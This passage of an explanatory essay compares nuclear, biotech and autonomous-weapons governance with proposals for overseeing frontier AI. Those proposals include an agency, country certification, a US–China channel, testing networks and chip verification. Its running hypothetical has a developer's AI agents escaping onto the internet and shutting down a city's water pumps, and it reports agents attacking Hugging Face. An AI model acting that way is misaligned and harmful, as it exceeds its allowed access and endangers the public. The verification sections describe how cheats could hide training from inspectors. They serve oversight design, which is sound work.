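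The inspections, known as safeguards, resemble a financial audit. A country declares how much material it has and where. Inspectors then count fuel rods, weigh containers and take samples, and they leave seals and cameras behind to reveal tampering between visits. For each plant they calculate:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock

The agency looks for the loss of a "significant quantity" of nuclear material, roughly the amount that might be enough to make a first bomb. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The agency aims to detect a loss of separated plutonium within about a month, because a state could quickly turn it into a bomb.

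Accounting alone cannot always detect theft. Suppose a large plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and can measure it to within 1%. The margin of error is then 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, so a thief could take enough for a bomb without the loss showing in the accounts. Seals and cameras help to cover this gap.

Nuclear inspection is possible because fissile material is rare, hard to produce and physical. Inspectors can detect missing material by weighing what remains, but only if they know the material exists. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered that Iraq had run a secret enrichment programme, partly at a site they had visited regularly. They had missed it because they checked only the material that Iraq declared. Most countries have since accepted the Additional Protocol, which gives the International Atomic Energy Agency access to more places and lets it test dust for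 traces of enriched uranium.

The International Atomic Energy Agency can report suspected violations but cannot stop them. In 1992 its samples suggested that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. North Korea refused further access, later left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and tested a bomb in 2006. The agency can refer such cases to the Security Council, but any of the five permanent members, all of which have nuclear weapons, can veto penalties.

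Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, fewer than the 15 or 20 that President Kennedy feared in 1963 might have them by 1975. International inspections deserve some of the credit, because a country that knows its neighbours are being inspected has less reason to build a bomb in self-defence. American promises to defend allies probably also helped a great deal, so the low number doesn't show how much inspections achieved on their own.

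### Human control that one person holds

Inspectors have no say over how a nuclear power uses its weapons. An American president can legally order a nuclear launch without the agreement of Congress, the defence secretary or a general. The officers who receive the order have to confirm that it came from the president, but they don't have to judge whether it is wise. In 1973 Harold Hering, an air force major training to launch missiles, asked how he could know that an order came from a sane president. The air force took him off the course and later discharged him.

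Humans thus have full control over the decision to launch, but the billions of people it could kill have no way to correct it. Promises to keep AI out of nuclear decisions don't change this. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Peru and, according to the White House's written account, affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The commitment was clear but narrow, and neither leader offered the other a way to check it. A president with a few minutes to decide might also simply follow a computer's advice.

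Donald Trump and Xi reached a broader and much vaguer understanding in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The only detailed account comes from Treasury Secretary Bessent, who spoke to CNBC the next day. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him giving two different versions of what the leaders agreed. In one, humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the other, no "major military operation" should begin without human involvement. The first version would require a person to take part each time a drone picked a target, while the second would allow a general to order an offensive and leave every strike in it to machines.

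Without a written text, outsiders cannot tell which version is right. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that the Chinese state news agency Xinhua said only that Xi wanted the two countries to work together to keep AI under human control. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

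Kitsch Liao, a China specialist at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the leaders had identified a real danger. Without clear rules on which decisions people must make, he said, commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. An unwritten understanding cannot set those rules, but it may help officials negotiate them later.

### Asilomar and the gene-edited babies

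In biology, scientists made the first rules. In the early 1970s they learned to join DNA from different organisms, producing what is called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put genes from a virus that causes tumours in animals into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues worried that the bacterium might escape and spread cancer, and he postponed the experiment. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists publicly asked researchers everywhere to hold off on certain experiments until they understood the risks better, and researchers appear to have complied.

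About 140 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide how to resume research on recombinant DNA. They agreed to match precautions to the estimated danger. Researchers could do low-risk experiments on an ordinary laboratory bench, but riskier experiments would need a sealed laboratory and bacteria so weakened that they would die outside it. The participants considered a few experiments too dangerous to attempt.

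The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned these ideas into guidelines in 1976. A committee at each university had to review experiments, and a university that broke the rules could lose its grants. Companies that used their own money did not have to follow the guidelines, though most said they did. As years passed without a serious accident, the NIH relaxed the rules in stages.

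Asilomar shows that competing scientists can pause together and then accept limits on their work. It is weaker evidence that such limits can contain a real danger, since the experiments turned out to be much safer than feared. The pause was also short, and the researchers who kept to it had no products to sell.

Critics of the conference objected to who had made the decisions. The organisers chose the participants, most of whom wanted to get back to work, and kept biological weapons and the alteration of human genes off the agenda. Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that scientists alone had decided to impose the moratorium and then to lift it. People who lived near the laboratories, whom an escaped organism would have reached first, had no say.

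When Harvard planned a laboratory for riskier experiments in 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted such work for several months and appointed a board of residents that included a nurse, a nun and a structural engineer. The board questioned scientists on both sides and recommended allowing the research with extra precautions. Its work suggests that people outside a field can judge its risks sensibly if they have enough time and can hear experts disagree.

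Asilomar's omission of weapons proved serious. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development of such weapons, came into force a month later but had no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined the treaty but ran a huge secret programme that used the new genetic techniques to improve its weapons. Governments later drafted an inspection system, but the United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose American companies' secrets. The first objection has some force. A few cells can grow into a dangerous quantity in ordinary equipment, so inspectors can't look for a missing amount of material, as they can with 8 kg of plutonium.

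The rules on changing human genes depended even more on trust. In November 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos, hoping to protect them from HIV. Chinese regulations already forbade such editing, and an international meeting of scientists had called it irresponsible in 2015. But the regulations carried weak penalties, and Chinese investigators concluded that somebody had forged the ethical approval. Several foreign scientists had known or suspected what he was planning but did not stop him.

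Many scientists had the skill to do this, and it took only one to go ahead, much as the unilateralist's curse would predict. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison in 2019, and China later made such experiments a specific crime. These penalties may deter others, but the girls will carry the genetic changes for life and may pass them on to their children.

### Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

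States began discussing autonomous weapons before many existed. In November 2013, the year the phrase "meaningful human control" entered the debate, the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to hold talks on them. The treaty, which now has 128 members, already restricted weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, experts met informally in 2014, 2015 and 2016, and states then set up a formal group to continue the work.

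In 2021 dozens of countries wanted a ban, but the convention works by consensus, and Russia, the United States and others were opposed. That year's review conference could not agree to negotiate a ban and only told the experts to continue their work, as News' *No clear mandate for negotiations on outlawing killer robots* (2021) reported. In 2023 the members gave the experts the narrower task of drafting, by consensus, the elements of an "instrument" without deciding whether it would be legally binding, as UNODA (2025), the UN's disarmament office, records.

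The group met for 30 days over three years and finished in the early hours of 5 September 2026. Its text describes what an autonomous weapon is and says that people must exercise control and judgement to comply with the laws of war. At a meeting the following week, Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who led the group, called this a monumental result, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*.

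States had weakened the text to reach the agreement. On the last day, American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising it in private, according to a Washington Post investigation summarised in IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*. They removed requirements for people to review targets identified by AI before an attack and for weapons to behave predictably and reliably. They also removed references to explaining how a system had reached its decision. The final text requires human judgement but lacks these provisions, which would have given the person in charge much of the information she needs to exercise it.

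### Why the United States and Russia object

American officials do not argue that machines should decide whom to kill. Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) sets out their three main arguments:

- The laws of war already require human judgement, because an attacker must tell civilians from soldiers, weigh the harm to civilians and take precautions.
- A fixed standard of control could put American forces at a disadvantage against enemies who ignore it.
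- Commanders, operators and the people who approve a weapon remain responsible for what it does.

The United States prefers to require an "appropriate" level of judgement, which can vary with the weapon and the mission. In March 2026 its delegates rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. Some flexibility is reasonable, because a ship's crew defending itself against a swarm of drones has less time to consider each target than a pilot circling over a city.

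But a flexible standard is hard to enforce. The same article describes reports that Israeli officers in Gaza spent about 20 seconds on each person an AI system called Lavender had marked as a target, and that about 10% of the system's choices were wrong. An army could still call this human judgement, and a treaty that required only an "appropriate" amount would let each army decide whether it was enough.

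Russia makes a similar argument more bluntly. In the United Nations transcript, its delegate says that existing law fully covers these weapons, that he has seen no convincing case for new restrictions, and that the weapons could reduce harm to civilians. He calls human control important but wants each state to choose its own form of it. This would let Russia accept the principle while remaining the sole judge of its own compliance.

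Both governments could also point out that nobody has a good way to check whether states are obeying a ban. The same drone can wait for a person's approval or attack on its own, depending on its software, and an army can change that software after an inspection. This is a serious weakness in any treaty, though a state that wanted one could try to solve it.

### Two more years

The review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Russia, without support from any other state, blocked the agenda on the first day by demanding that observers speak only at the end, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*. Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, had proposed negotiations on binding rules. By the middle of the week, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of them, in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous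 weapons*. The month before, in a UN General Assembly committee, 163 states had backed a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument.

Reports differ on where some countries stood. IBTimes UK, relaying the American broadcaster NPR, includes France and Germany among the countries that wanted a strict timetable for binding rules. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, relaying The Guardian, puts them with the arms producers that preferred a non-binding agreement. France's position in September may explain the confusion, because France said it could support treaty negotiations but would work with others on a mandate that everyone could accept. Antena 3 also reports that China expressed support for, or openness to, a new protocol, though a country risks little by doing so when another is expected to object.

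Some delegations at the conference refused to accept the word "negotiation", so the final text says "elaboration", as Digi24's *ONU a convenit să elaboreze reguli pentru armele autonome letale* explains. The experts, who must again work by consensus, will spend 2027 and 2028 developing an instrument and will then recommend whether it should be legally binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told reporters that the path to a binding treaty was "still open", according to A News.

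She was right that no state had ruled it out, but the new mandate gives any objector another chance to rule it out in 2028. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said that some countries had the power and others had the majority. Human Rights Watch (2026) accuses some states of "weaponizing" the consensus rule to prevent progress. Defenders of the rule reply that it keeps the military powers in the talks. South Africa, which wants treaty negotiations, warned in September against moving them elsewhere because rival forums could deepen the divisions.

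A majority of countries could still negotiate a treaty outside the convention. Countries that could not get strong enough rules under it banned landmines in 1997 and cluster bombs in 2008 through separate treaties. A News notes that the General Assembly could start negotiations on autonomous weapons in the same way. But diplomats warned in 2021 that a ban would do little good if the countries making the weapons stayed out. The United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine treaty, and in 2025 several of Russia's European neighbours decided to leave it because they feared an invasion.

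### Collingridge's dilemma

People often explain such failures with a dilemma that the British scholar David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so many people and businesses depend on it that change is slow and expensive. Collingridge mentions an early British commission on motor cars that worried most about the dust cars raised from unsurfaced roads. By the time the larger problems became clear, people had arranged their towns and working lives around cars.

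The atomic bomb only partly fits the idea that a technology is easy to control before its effects are understood and hard to control once people depend on it. Everyone knew what the bomb did after Hiroshima, and in 1946 only one country had it, with just a few built, so control should have been as easy as it would ever be. The Baruch Plan failed because neither the United States nor the Soviet Union would act first and trust the other to follow. Armed forces and alliances soon came to rely on nuclear weapons, which made them very hard to give up. South Africa showed that it is possible when it dismantled the six bombs it had built and let the IAEA check.

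Recombinant DNA is a better example of how to escape the dilemma. Collingridge advised people to prefer decisions they could correct later over attempts to predict a technology's effects. The Asilomar scientists did not know how dangerous their experiments were, so they began with strict rules, and the NIH loosened them as it learned more. Tightening loose rules would have been much harder once researchers and companies depended on them. The same approach could not help with the edited embryos, because nobody could reverse the decision once the children were born.

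For years, governments could not agree on what an autonomous weapon was, partly because the technology kept changing. Then armies began using AI to help choose targets in real wars, and in den Bosch told Reuters in March 2026 that further delay would leave the talks "overtaken by technological developments", as ThePrint reported. Members of the convention under which the talks are held had banned blinding lasers in 1995, before any army was known to have used them in battle. They could foresee exactly what such a laser would do, and few commanders thought they needed one. Many commanders do want autonomous weapons, and better forecasts of the harm might not change that.

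### What carries over to AI

The table compares the attempts on the four questions.

| Attempt | What people wanted to control | Who could check | Who could block | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | Uranium, dangerous plants and bombs | The proposed authority | Either superpower | No agreement |
| IAEA safeguards | Nuclear material in countries without the bomb | International inspectors | A state that refuses access, or a permanent Security Council member that vetoes penalties | Nine nuclear powers, fewer than many people feared |
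| Asilomar and the NIH guidelines | Risky DNA experiments | University committees | The committees and the funder could block an experiment | Wide compliance, and looser rules later |
| Rules against gene-edited babies | Changes that children inherit | Local ethics committees | The regulator, if it knew | One scientist broke them |
| Autonomous weapons talks | Machines that choose and attack targets | No agreed inspectors | Any of 128 states | Two more years of talks |

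Inspectors could count advanced chips somewhat as they count fuel rods, but the comparison weakens with time. The IAEA's benchmark amount of plutonium has stayed the same for decades, while better training methods keep reducing the number of chips needed for a given ability. If that number fell by two-thirds a year, the hypothetical rate used earlier, a developer would need only 1/27 of the chips after three years. Inspectors still looking for data centres of the original size would miss the smaller one that developer could use.

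Once a model is trained, AI looks more like biology, because copied weights are as hard to contain as a living organism. AI is in one respect harder to govern than recombinant DNA was, because the NIH could threaten to withdraw a laboratory's money and no public funder has that power over OpenAI or Google. But AI developers depend on a few chip suppliers, which gives those suppliers' governments some of the same influence.

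The Acheson–Lilienthal advisers' argument about intentions applies almost unchanged to AI. A data centre that trains a model for drug research can also train one that helps to design weapons, and an inspector cannot tell from the building what the owners will do next year. A rule about who may train very large models at all would be easier to check than a rule about what the models are for, but it would give a great deal of power to whoever granted permission.

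The dispute over who should move first has also returned. Dario Amodei wants the United States and its allies to keep their lead over China while they slow down, and a Chinese official could object to that much as Gromyko objected to the Baruch Plan. Governments could ease the problem by taking small steps and letting each side check one step before taking the next, but they would first need to agree on what to count and allow foreign inspectors to count it.

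Almost every government accepts the phrase "human control", including Russia, and the United States accepts a similar one. But in Geneva, both countries resisted rules that would let anyone else judge whether they had kept humans in control.

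## Ways to divide oversight among many actors

Any plan to share oversight of frontier AI must specify who may judge whom. The four main designs are a single international agency, country certification backed by trade rules, an understanding between the United States and China, and a network of testing institutes and standards bodies. A hypothetical incident makes them easier to compare.

Northgate, a developer in country A, finishes training a model in March. Its staff find that the model can break into well-protected industrial software, which puts it above a capability threshold that Northgate has promised to respect. They carry on testing it anyway. In April, some of Northgate's agents get onto the internet and shut down the pumps that supply a city in country B, leaving people there without running water for two days. Engineers in B can tell that somebody attacked them, but not who.

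People in B will want to know what happened, whether anyone competent can test the model, who can order Northgate to stop, and who is accountable to them. Currently, they would depend on the goodwill of Northgate and A's government, much as Australia depended on OpenAI after the Medicare intrusion.

### One international agency

An agency could do anything from hosting discussions to policing compliance. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020) proposes an agency that would begin as a forum for debating policy and regulate more as governments came to support it. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes a range of powers, the mildest of which is having countries report on their own compliance. A stronger agency would check whether each country has good rules and enforces them, and the most intrusive would find and inspect large data centres itself.

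*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty and one of the more intrusive proposals. It would ban very large training runs and create a technical body to check that existing chips do only permitted work, such as running today's chatbots. If the body could not be confident of this, the owner would have to switch the chips off and let inspectors keep confirming that they are off.

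Under that treaty, Northgate could not lawfully have trained its model if the run was large enough. A milder agency that licensed training instead of banning it could have learned of the test result in March, repeated the test and ordered Northgate to stop before anyone lost their water. B would have a seat on the agency's governing body and could demand an explanation. On paper, this design does best on every question B's people would ask, because a single body has the access, the competence and the power to stop a developer, and gets its jurisdiction from its members.

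But it works only if A joins. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* predicts that governments will be reluctant to hand over such sensitive decisions. Chatham House argues that China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential weights and training methods, and that the United States has no incentive to accept treaty limits when it can regulate its own companies. President Trump has since said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. An agency with all this power would also need someone able to correct it.

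Some governments want to try regardless. In September 2026 the leaders of Finland and Norway launched a statement, reproduced in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). It asks companies for mandatory testing before release, and governments for common standards and shared reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold. If such an institution had existed in March, and Northgate had reported its result, B could have attended a meeting about the model a month before the attack.

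The Call's original signatories came from 20 countries and the EU. Press reports credited it to 22 states, but the list has 22 names, including two Finns and the president of the European Commission. The statement stayed open for others to endorse, and by 13 October *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer* (Komaitis, 2026) put the number of countries at more than 30. But they had only agreed to explore an institution, and the countries with the most frontier developers were not among the original signatories.

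The United Nations has two bodies for AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses the evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance gives governments somewhere to discuss it. Neither can inspect a company or order it to do anything. The Security Council met on AI on 23 September, when Sam Altman and Dario Amodei briefed it. It can make decisions that bind every UN member, but the United States and China are permanent members, so either could veto an order against one of its own companies.

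### Certification of countries

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose an agency that never has to inspect a developer. Their International AI Organization would certify countries rather than companies, in roughly these steps:

1. A few governments found the organisation and agree on minimum rules for AI.
2. The organisation checks whether each country has adopted the rules and enforces them.
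3. Certified countries ban imports of goods that contain AI from uncertified countries, or that companies made with its help.
4. They can also refuse to export specialised chips and other inputs to uncertified countries.

Countries could have to adopt both bans to be certified, so each new member would add to the pressure on the countries outside. Trager and colleagues borrow from the bodies that oversee civil aviation, shipping and money laundering. The International Civil Aviation Organization, for example, audits how well governments supervise their airlines, and other governments can refuse flights from a country whose supervision is poor.

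Some invented figures show how many members the scheme needs. Suppose lax rules are worth $10 billion a year to A's companies, which earn $50 billion a year abroad from goods made with AI. If certified countries account for a share *m* of those foreign earnings, A does better to tighten its rules when

50 × *m* > 10, or *m* > 20%

This supports the hope of Trager, Kreps and Harack, in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, that a few major players could start the scheme and others would follow. The scheme would not work if the founders were mostly small markets. The threat is also not very credible, because the founders would have to give up A's products, and if A were the United States, their own hospitals and offices might depend on its models.

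The import ban would also be hard to enforce, because a customs officer can't tell from looking at a car whether an uncertified model helped to design it. She would have to rely on the manufacturer's paperwork, from a country whose supervision the organisation had already judged inadequate. Chips are easier to withhold because so few companies make them, but withholding them works only if the governments of the countries where those companies are based join.

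In the Northgate case, A's own regulator would be responsible for learning of the test result, checking it and stopping the work. The organisation would never see the model. If the regulator failed, B could complain and A could lose its certificate. That threat gives A a good reason to supervise Northgate properly beforehand, but any review of the certificate would finish long after the city's water was restored. Trager and colleagues also exclude systems that governments build for military or intelligence purposes, so B could not complain if Northgate's model were one of these.

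### An understanding between two governments

Most frontier developers are American or Chinese, so an understanding between those two governments could cover nearly all of them without waiting for other governments to join. Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official accounts, which match closely. The main difference is that the White House calls the subject "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, while China calls it AI.

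The United States and China differ more on what to discuss. Treasury Secretary Bessent expects the talks to cover pre-release checks on advanced systems and human authority over important decisions, but China's public summary mentioned neither, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Bessent also said the two sides would share testing methods, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports. By 17 November the governments had not announced a separate date for the exchange due that month.

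The channel was compared to the Cold War "red telephone" when the White House announced it, but Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using it. Nearly two months later, EconoTimes found that this was still unexplained, and could not establish who would staff the channel or what either side should do after an alert. It cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

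That danger is clear if A is the United States and B is China. Chinese engineers find American software in their pumps, and their government has to decide within hours whether this is an accident or an act of war. A prompt, believable call from Washington would be extremely valuable, but Washington can only report what it knows. OpenAI did not find out that its agents had attacked Hugging Face until a week after the attack had ended, so the US government would have had nothing to report.

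A crisis line also works only if officials answer it. One interviewee in the Institute for Security and Technology's *CATALINK China* (2024) observes that China usually prefers private, direct contact to defuse crises. Yet during the balloon incident of 2023, Chinese officials did not answer an American call on a crisis line. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren conclude from the two countries' talks about encounters between their forces at sea that such talks can last if the meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides benefit. logogram, in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, similarly recommends using the channel often outside emergencies, so that officials on each end are used to talking to each other.

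Logogram would keep the channel voluntary, with no enforceable commitments, which makes it easier for both governments to accept but means only A's government could order Northgate to stop. If B were Kenya or Brazil, the channel would not help it, since neither Washington nor Beijing would have to pass on the warning. An understanding between two governments gives them power over most of the world's developers but gives nobody else a way to hold them to account.

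### A network with no centre

The political economist Elinor Ostrom spent much of her career studying polycentric arrangements, in which many independent bodies share the work of governing. She and her colleagues found that in American cities, small police departments did at least as well as large ones at patrolling and answering calls, while large organisations were better at running crime laboratories. Since different tasks suit bodies of different sizes, it makes sense to divide public work by task.

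Testing whether an AI model can help design a pathogen is more like running a crime laboratory, because it needs rare specialists and expensive equipment. Noticing that a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in Swahili is more like patrolling. Komaitis similarly argues that a researcher in Nairobi may see risks that an evaluator in Silicon Valley misses.

Komaitis supports the testing and reporting that the Call for Control demands, but he doubts that a new international institution is the right next step. His model is the internet, where separate organisations set technical standards and allocate addresses, and none runs the whole network. After a self-copying program called the Morris worm disrupted much of the internet in 1988, governments, companies and universities built their own emergency teams. In 1990 some of these teams founded FIRST, a forum for sharing warnings and coordinating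 across borders.

He wants public institutes for AI safety to develop in the same way. They would share methods, results and incident reports, and each would have controlled access to models. Governments would set rules, companies would supply information, and independent researchers would check their claims, so no single actor would control the knowledge needed to govern AI.

Standards bodies would help an institute in one country use another's results. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) points out that international networks already let countries recognise one another's certificates for other products, though somebody would have to extend these networks to AI. *Position* (2026) favours shared technical standards but warns that they can entrench large companies, which can pay for compliance more easily than small companies or those in poorer countries.

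With such a network, B's emergency team could send the traces of the attack to other teams and might identify Northgate within days. Several institutes could test the model and compare their answers, if Northgate or A's government gave them access. But none of them could order Northgate to stop. Komaitis acknowledges that AI is much more concentrated than the internet. This matters because an internet provider under attack can block traffic from another network, but a testing institute has no comparable way to protect itself from a developer that shuts it out.

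Ostrom's own work suggests that the missing element is enforcement, which a polycentric system can have only if somebody supplies it. Among farmers and fishers who had shared water or fishing grounds successfully for generations, she found people who watched for cheating and answered to the other users. She also found penalties that began small and grew with repeated offences.

### The Paris declaration and the four designs

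The declaration that governments and companies signed in Paris on 9 November 2026 is closest to this last design, because it gives different duties to different actors. According to the text on Government.nl:

- **Developers** commit to disclose what their models can do and the known risks, to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and to be able to shut a model down, even during training or internal use.
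- **Governments** commit to offer whistleblowers confidential channels, and recognise a need to clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including across borders.
- **Governments, developers and researchers together** commit to common methods of evaluation, a public store of their non-sensitive results, and early warning of serious incidents.

Requiring developers to be able to shut down models in internal use improves on rules that apply only from release, because it would cover a prototype like the one mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face. But it would not require developers to use that ability. In the provision on evaluation, the words "where appropriate" leave them considerable room to refuse.

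Published lists of the signatories differ. Government.nl lists nine governments and nine companies. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists ten companies, including Sakana AI, but only six countries, leaving out Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The declaration was open to new signatures, which may explain some of the difference. Neither list includes the United States, China, Google or Meta.

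The next table follows the Northgate incident through all four designs, assuming that each one works as its supporters intend.

| Design | Who learns of it | Who can test the model | Who can order a stop | Who answers to B | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agency | The agency, in March | The agency | The agency | The agency, through B's seat on its governing body | A refuses to join, or the agency itself goes wrong |
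| Certification | A's regulator | A's regulator | A's government | A's government, if B is a member and complains | The penalty comes late, and members may not dare to impose it |
| US–China understanding | Whichever government hosts the developer, then the other | The host government | The host government | Nobody, unless B is one of the two | Nobody has agreed on what counts as an incident |
| Network | B's own team, with help from others | Several institutes, if they get access | A's government | Nobody is obliged to, though the findings become public | The network has no power of its own |

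These designs can be combined. For example, a network of institutes could do the testing that certification relies on, and trade rules would give a developer's home government a reason to act on the results. B could also act for itself. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which rates governments, includes joint investigations and enforcement against foreign AI providers among its criteria. But a joint investigation still requires A's agreement.

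### How verification could work

Whichever design they choose, governments need some way to check that others are keeping their promises. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) say an inspector has to confirm both that the work a country declares is what it claims to be and that the country is not doing undeclared work. Their working paper draws on 18 interviews with experts and has not had formal peer review.

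A country would first declare its large data centres and the chips in them. Inspectors could then check the declaration against manufacturers' sales records and count the chips on site. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates inspections as usable now, but they require many people and do not provide continuous monitoring.

Inspectors could also check a chip's location remotely. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes timing how long a chip takes to answer a trusted server. A signal in an optical fibre covers about 200 km in a millisecond, so a chip that answers within 4 milliseconds can be no more than 400 km away, since the signal has to travel there and back. An owner can make a chip seem further away by delaying the answer, but cannot make it seem closer unless another machine can impersonate it.

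The next step is to find out what the chips are doing. Suppose a site has 100,000 chips and inspectors check a 90-day period, which is 9 million chip-days of possible work. The owner's records account for 8.7 million, including time when chips stood idle. The missing 300,000 chip-days would be enough to run about 3,300 chips for the whole period.

The missing work looks suspicious, but it could be a measurement error. Inspectors might estimate the total from the site's electricity use, and that estimate might be wrong by 5% either way. An error of that size would be 450,000 chip-days, or 5,000 chips running for 90 days. Baker and colleagues count thousands of chips running for several months as large-scale use, so a country could hide the kind of project the inspectors were looking for within the margin of error.

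Better instruments would narrow the margin. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), researchers recorded the electric current that an Nvidia H200 chip drew while it trained models, ran them and did work unrelated to AI. They also hid some training inside work declared as answering users' requests, as a cheat might. Such experiments are useful, but hidden training is much easier to catch on a test chip than in a data centre whose owner is trying to deceive the inspectors.

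Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification. Each could in principle provide a separate check, so anyone trying to cheat would have to get past all six.

| Layer | How it would work | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep protected records of what they do | Countries may not trust the chips' makers, and older chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted read the data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
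| Physical sensors | Meters estimate total computing, and trusted computers repeat part of the declared work | Nobody has solved all the technical problems |
| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations through protected channels | It depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Some people lie well |
| Intelligence agencies | Each country spies on the others | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

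The layers that rely on people could start soonest. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that countries could set up whistleblower programmes and interviews in under a year, with promises of asylum for people who report violations.

The effectiveness of whistleblowing depends heavily on how many people know the secret. If 200 people know of a forbidden project and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%. If only 20 people know, it falls to 18%. As AI does more of the work of building AI, a developer may need fewer people, which would weaken this safeguard just as the models became more dangerous.

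### What inspectors would miss and what they might learn

Baker and colleagues found a plausible way to solve every problem they identified, but they expect that cheats could evade the chip-based and sensor-based layers until researchers make substantial progress. Their methods are also designed for large projects. Northgate's training run would be visible, and inspectors might confirm that Northgate had reported its test results honestly. They would probably not notice a few agents breaking into a water company, because that might not take many chips.

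A country could also pass every inspection while following a rule that no longer worked. For example, better training methods could make a limit on computing power too high. Baker and colleagues leave the choice of rules to other research.

Inspectors would learn little about chips made in China from American manufacturers' records, so China would have to declare those chips or let inspectors into its factories. Bessent said in November that Chinese companies were ordering few H200s because China was trying to build its own supply, according to The Straits Times.

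Inspections would also expose things each side wants to hide. Access to a model's weights could let a rival steal the model, and access to its code or training data could reveal how to build a better one. A device that reads the traffic between chips might collect all three. Chinese officials might reasonably suspect that an American inspection scheme was a spying operation, and American companies would have the same worry about Chinese inspectors.

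One way to check a secret model without revealing it to people is to have an AI evaluator examine it inside a sealed computer and report only whether it passed an agreed test. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* puts tools of this kind one to four years away. Both sides would have to trust the evaluator and the computer it ran on, which is difficult when one side supplied the chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) addresses part of this problem by looking for a way to record what enters and leaves a group of chips without a processor that both sides trust.

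Verification could also concentrate power. If the chip feature that records an owner's work could also switch the chip off, whoever controlled that feature could disable a country's AI. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action. They would also limit inspections to very large projects, which would spare universities and small companies.

### Whether enforcement can wait

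Nothing governments agreed to in 2026 would have forced Northgate to stop. Stanciuc reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thinks the Paris declaration lacks the means to enforce compliance, and that the text sets no shared limits on risk. Chatham House makes the same complaint about international institutions in general, and adds that the UN, when it works by consensus, tends to settle on whatever its least willing member will accept.

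Supporters of these agreements can reply that shared tests and reporting have to come before penalties. Suppose A and B agree that nobody may keep running a model that crosses the threshold for breaking into industrial software. A's institute tests Northgate's model and puts it just below the threshold, while B's institute uses different tasks and puts it well above. A would refuse to act, and might be sincere. A penalty is of little use until both countries accept the same test, which the Paris signatories have promised to develop.

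This is a good reason to delay penalties for crossing a threshold, but a poor reason to keep everything else voluntary. A government doesn't need an agreed test to make a developer report that its agents have broken into somebody's water supply. August (2026), in *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI*, proposes three duties that any country could write into its own law:

- Developers register a frontier model before deploying it.
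- They report incidents by a fixed legal deadline.
- Independent auditors can examine test environments as well as finished products.

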